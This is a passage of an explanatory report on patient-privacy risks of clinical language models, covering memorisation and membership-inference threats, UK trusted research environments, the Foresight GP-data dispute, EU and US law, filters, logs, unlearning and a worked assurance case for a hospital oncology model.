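| Public weights that anyone can download | Send unlimited prompts, read the probabilities, remove any filter and train the model further | Warn people, but not recall the copies |
| Access through a website or other interface | Send prompts, perhaps from many accounts | Block accounts, add filters or replace the model |
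| Use inside one hospital | Use a staff account, with whatever staff know about patients | The same, and find out who sent the prompt |
| Use only inside a secure data environment | Recognise a patient while working, or hide data in a file that staff approve for export | Close the project and stop files from leaving |

A narrow interface denies attackers their best tools, but one that also returns token probabilities or lets customers fine-tune the model makes some of them available again. In their 2026 review of clinical models, Tonekaboni and colleagues put open fine-tuning interfaces in the same high-risk group as downloadable weights.

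Attackers inside a hospital have less technical access but often know more about the patients. A billing clerk can look up the appointment details that worked best as a prompt in the family-practice test. If the hospital trained the model on its own notes, a dishonest clerk could open Ellen Marsh's chart instead of querying the model. But the record system logs who opens a chart, while a question to the model leaves no trace unless the hospital logs prompts too. If a vendor trained the model on another hospital's notes, the clerk could use it to learn about patients whose charts he or she can't open.

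Tonekaboni and colleagues propose matching controls to what someone must already know to cause a leak and what the leak reveals. A model that leaks to anyone would then need tighter access than one that leaks only to people with details from a clinic. This approach is sensible for a public release but gives little reassurance inside a hospital, where most users have those details.

### Checking a model before it leaves

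Secure data environments in the UK, also called trusted research environments, follow principles known as the Five Safes. Projects need approval as a proper use of the data (safe projects), and researchers need training and accreditation (safe people). The computing facility must prevent copying (safe settings), and the data must have identifiers removed (safe data). Staff check every file before it leaves (safe outputs), which DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* calls disclosure control.

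Staff can check a table by reading it. If it shows that two people in Little Wexcombe have HIV, they can ask the researcher to combine the village's figures with those of its neighbours. They can't check a file of eight billion model weights this way. The file could contain patient data because a careless researcher saved records with the model, a dishonest one hid them there, or the model memorised them in training. Some simpler kinds of model always contain real records, because they compare each new patient with stored ones.

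The GRAIMATTER project drew up recommendations for these checks in 2022. Under these, researchers would describe the extra risk of releasing a model in their ethics application, before training it, so that the committee can weigh the risk against the benefits. SACRO, a later project, produced open-source software that runs membership inference attacks on a trained model and reports the results to the person checking it. The software is better suited to models that classify records than to models that write text. *GRAIMATTER Guidelines and Resources for AI Model Access*, a University of Dundee project page, lists work from 2025 on a broader framework called RELEASE-AI.

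These tools do not make the checks routine. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking a model as still a specialist activity. The GRAIMATTER recommendations also assume that researchers train the model entirely inside the environment, but most clinical language models are public models trained further on notes. An attacker can download the same public model and use it as the reference for a membership test, so the checker should run that test before release.

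medConfidential, a group that campaigns on the confidentiality of NHS records, argues that large models should not leave at all. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it proposes that researchers test their models inside the environment and export only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Other people can check and challenge a finding of that kind. This works well for research questions, but not for a tool that drafts discharge letters, which is useful only where clinicians write them. For such a tool, the hospital has to run the model in its own secure system or accept the risk of a release.

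The other safeguards also depend on the environment working as described. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the analysis platform of UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health data, had a function that let researchers download the data, and that many copies ended up online.

### Foresight and the GP records

The largest British dispute over a health model was about permission to use the data, and no one reported that the model had leaked any. In May 2025, King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced that researchers were training a model called Foresight on NHS data from 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure data environment. The training data were coded events, not clinicians' notes. Richard Dobson, one of the project's leaders, called the data "broad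 but shallow" and hoped to add notes later.

According to a conference abstract published by HDR UK (2025), the national institute for health data science, Foresight had 243 million weights, or about four per person. The family-practice model had nine billion weights for about 27,000 patients, or more than 300,000 per patient. Foresight therefore cannot have memorised most people's histories in any detail, but it could still have memorised some unusual or repeated records.

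Some of the data came from GP records that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known about this use. According to RCGP (2025), the committee called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project.

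medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, alleges that Foresight never went before NHS England's independent advisory group on data. The project was one of many under an older Covid-19 programme, whose own board, run by HDR UK, approved them. NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025 and sent the pending projects to the advisory group, which did not support most of them as first submitted.

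The complaint also disputes a minister's description of the data as anonymised. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but it had kept the dates of medical events. A woman who has given birth three times almost certainly has a set of dates that no one else shares, and anyone who knows those dates could find the rest of her record.

According to medConfidential, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made the decisions about access, and the ICO accepted that NHS England was the responsible party, which medConfidential disputes. In September 2025, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). In mid-2026, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused, and medConfidential quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say they had not yet asked to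 export even summary results.

The government has since widened the permitted uses of these records. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) describes new rules for sharing the GP data for research beyond Covid-19, where patients have consented.

The check on outputs seems to have worked, since nothing left the environment. The dispute was about whether the project should have been there. A hospital that trains a model on patients' notes could face the same objection even if the model passed every privacy test.

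### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law applies to a model's developer unless the model is anonymous. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous once training is finished. The Board answered that it is not always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case.

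A model built to supply personal data about the people in its training data is never anonymous. For any other model, two likelihoods must both be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used:

1. that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, for example by analysing its weights;
2. that someone could obtain personal data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

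Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify patients. These depend on the time and money an attack would take, the other information an attacker might have, and the available technology. A model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but its test applies "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. A model that reveals nothing about 19,999 patients still fails if it reveals Marsh's HIV status to anyone who has her appointment letter. A clean audit helps, but the Board treats it as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

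A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to its weights, so the developer needs a legal basis for using them and must keep them secure. Because the notes concern health, the developer also needs one of the GDPR's limited exceptions for sensitive data, such as explicit consent. The opinion expressly leaves out the rules on sensitive data, although they matter most to a hospital.

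A hospital that buys a model should also ask how the developer got the data. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the buyer to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives a developer with a doubtful legal basis a strong reason to claim anonymity, so buyers should ask to see the tests that support the claim.

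### Questions the law leaves open

In 2025, after the EDPB's opinion, the EU court ruled that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. A hospital that receives a model trained elsewhere might therefore argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands, because it has no means of identifying the patients. The ruling concerned written comments, and how far it extends to model weights is unsettled.

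The EU's AI Act adds duties to manage risk, and it classes clinical AI as high-risk when the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that the Act sets no limits for memorisation or membership inference.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in 2025, will give approved users access to health records in secure processing environments. Most of its rules on research use apply only from March 2029. The regulation lists training algorithms among the permitted purposes, requires logs of who had access, and allows users to download only non-personal data. Researchers will therefore have to show that a trained model contains no personal data before they can take it out, which is the question the EDPB's test addresses.

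The EDPB's opinions do not bind UK regulators. In May 2026 the ICO was still developing its code of practice on AI (ICO, 2026). Stan (2026) reported that the ICO had secured changes to data practices from ten AI developers, although they made general models, not clinical ones.

In the United States, HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI) held by hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. PHI can be in any form or medium, so it could include model weights from which someone can extract a named patient's diagnosis. HIPAA predates such models and does not mention weights. A cautious hospital that trained a model on identifiable notes would treat the weights as PHI and would not publish them. Once public, the weights would also be available to people and companies that HIPAA does not regulate.

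Safe Harbor's actual knowledge test raises a different problem for models trained on de-identified notes. Suppose Harbour General removes the listed identifiers, trains a model, and then finds in an audit that the model's output points to Marsh. Tonekaboni and colleagues think this finding could undermine the hospital's claim that the notes were de-identified, but they say the law is uncertain. This uncertainty gives hospitals a reason not to audit their models. Regulators could remove that reason by stating that a hospital that audits its model and fixes what it finds will be no worse off than one that never checked.

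### Filters, limits and logs

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. De-identification software can miss disclosures when used as this filter, because it looks for identifiers in the answer, and in a targeted question the name is in the prompt. If Marsh's brother types her name and the model replies "HIV since 2009", the reply contains nothing that Safe Harbor would remove. A filter could instead block any reply that matches a long run of words from the training notes. It would miss reworded disclosures and block harmless template text, and the hospital would have to keep a searchable copy of the notes alongside the model.

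Tonekaboni and colleagues treat filters as a second line of defence, because users can get round them by asking repeatedly in different ways and because the memorised text stays in the weights. The EDPB likewise notes that controls on outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. Filters are more useful against accidental leaks. For example, the editing step that Chim and colleagues tested on AI scribes' notes removed many of them.

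Limits on the number of prompts slow bulk attacks. At 100 prompts a day, someone trying every patient in the family-practice collection once would need about 270 days with a single account. A limit does not protect Marsh from her brother, who needs only one prompt.

A log at least lets the hospital find out afterwards who asked about a patient, if someone reads it. But logs grow quickly. Griot and colleagues report that at Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital that runs a retrieval assistant on its own servers, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant in a one-month pilot. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations in five months. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 1,240 hours, more than one person's full-time work over that period.

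Voluntary feedback from users fell after the pilot, and Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals also need automated monitoring. A program could flag a clerk who asks about a patient with no appointment, or an account that asks the same question about hundreds of people. It would miss a single well-phrased question from someone who had a reason to open the chart.

The Brussels arrangement has privacy advantages. The hospital used an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, so prompts and documents did not have to go to an outside company, and retrieval keeps the notes out of the model's weights. The main remaining risks are that the assistant could fetch documents the user has no right to see and that the log is a new collection of sensitive records. The published figures show that clinicians found the tool useful, but not whether it kept patients' information private.

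### When staff use other tools

Controls on an approved model do not protect information that staff enter into a different one. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that individuals it did not name had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission. Stempniak (2026) reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the institution had learned of this on 6 September.

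The information included diagnoses, treatment plans, medical record numbers, and the dates and times of visits, but not names, addresses or Social Security numbers. The loss would have been much worse if it had included names, but the data were still not de-identified, because record numbers and dates are on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. Hospital staff could use a record number to identify a patient in seconds.

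Weill Cornell reported no evidence that unauthorised people had seen the information or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. A request for deletion gives less assurance than proof of deletion, and less still if a tool's operator has already trained a model on what users entered. The published account does not name the tools, so outsiders cannot tell whether this could have happened.

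An approved assistant may give staff less reason to use outside AI tools. Hospitals can also block known AI websites on their networks, but not on a researcher's home computer.

### Removing a patient from a model

If a hospital finds that its model reveals Marsh's diagnosis, it can switch the model off at once, but correcting it takes longer. The surest method is to retrain from the last version that had not seen her notes, leaving them out. That may be affordable for a model fine-tuned on one hospital's records, but it probably isn't affordable to do for one person when a developer trained the model from scratch on millions of patients' notes.

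Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. It adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain text. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend it "where feasible", along with filters and targeted retraining, and say that every fix should be tested against realistic attacks before anyone relies on it. Ordinary further training is not a substitute, because much of what a model has memorised can survive it.

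Removing a patient's notes from a model can also create a new leak. Someone who has both the old and new versions can compare them, and the notes that the new version predicts much less well are likely to be the ones the developer removed. A hospital that keeps the model on its own servers can delete the old version, but a developer that published the weights can't delete other people's copies, so releasing a new version would draw attention to the patient who asked for the removal.

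Withdrawal also requires a record of whose notes trained which version. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a scenario in which patients agreed to medical research, their hospital later contributed the records to a commercial model, and some patients withdrew their consent after their data had influenced the weights. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but neither it nor the AI Act specifies how that right applies to a trained model. There are also no clear criteria for how serious a leak must be before a developer has to act.

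### An assurance case for an oncology model

No single test or control is enough, so a hospital needs a way to show how its tests and controls fit together. An assurance case does this by linking a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The EDPB's list of documents that regulators should look for is a good source of evidence, and includes the threat model, the data protection officer's advice, the measures taken at each stage, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

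Suppose Harbour General fine-tunes a model on 300,000 de-identified notes from its 20,000 cancer patients. The model drafts summaries for the meetings where specialists plan treatment. It runs on the hospital's servers, and only the cancer team can use it. The hospital claims that, over the next year, the model will expose fewer than one in 1,000 of these patients to a user who knows a patient's name, date of birth and latest appointment. All the figures below are invented.

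| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients' names remained in the notes | Reviewers found a patient's name in 2 of 1,000 de-identified notes | The 1,000 notes are typical, and reviewers missed little |
| The model does not reveal diagnoses to such a user | No leaks among 3,000 patients chosen at random, with 20 outputs each, and an overtrained copy leaked as expected | No user has a better attack than the auditor's |
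| Only the cancer team can reach the model | Account records, and an outside team's failed attempt to copy the weights | Administrators follow the rules, and the hospital never shares the weights |
| The hospital would notice misuse | Monitoring flagged 41 of 50 staged attempts | Real misuse resembles the staged attempts |
| The hospital can withdraw the model | In a drill, staff switched it off in 20 minutes | No copies exist elsewhere |

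A rate of 2 in 1,000 would leave names in about 600 of the 300,000 notes, so the evidence for the first sub-claim is less reassuring than it looks. The second sub-claim matters more because it concerns what the model does with those names.

The audit covered 15% of the patients. If the model exposed 18 patients in all, the audit would have about a 5% chance (0.85^18) of missing every one. It can't rule out 18 exposed patients, which is 0.09% of the total and just within the claimed limit.

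The main weakness is that all 18 patients could have rare cancers. If 270 of the 20,000 patients have rare cancers, about 40 of them would have been in the random sample, and the audit would be consistent with the model exposing one in 15 of the 270. Patients with rare cancers are also the ones colleagues and neighbours could most easily recognise. The overall claim could therefore be true even if these patients faced a serious risk.

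The hospital can fix this with little extra work by testing the other 230 patients with rare cancers. If it finds no leaks, it will have tested the whole group, and the remaining doubt is whether someone could find a better attack. If it finds a leak, it should remove that patient's notes, retrain the model and repeat the audit.

Even a complete audit would not make the model anonymous under the EDPB's test, because the audit covers text prompts from staff but not extraction from the weights. An EU hospital in this position should treat the weights as personal data and have a legal basis for using them. If Harbour General later wanted to give the model to another hospital, it would have to build a new case, because the third sub-claim would no longer hold and the other hospital's staff could learn about patients whose charts they have no right to open.
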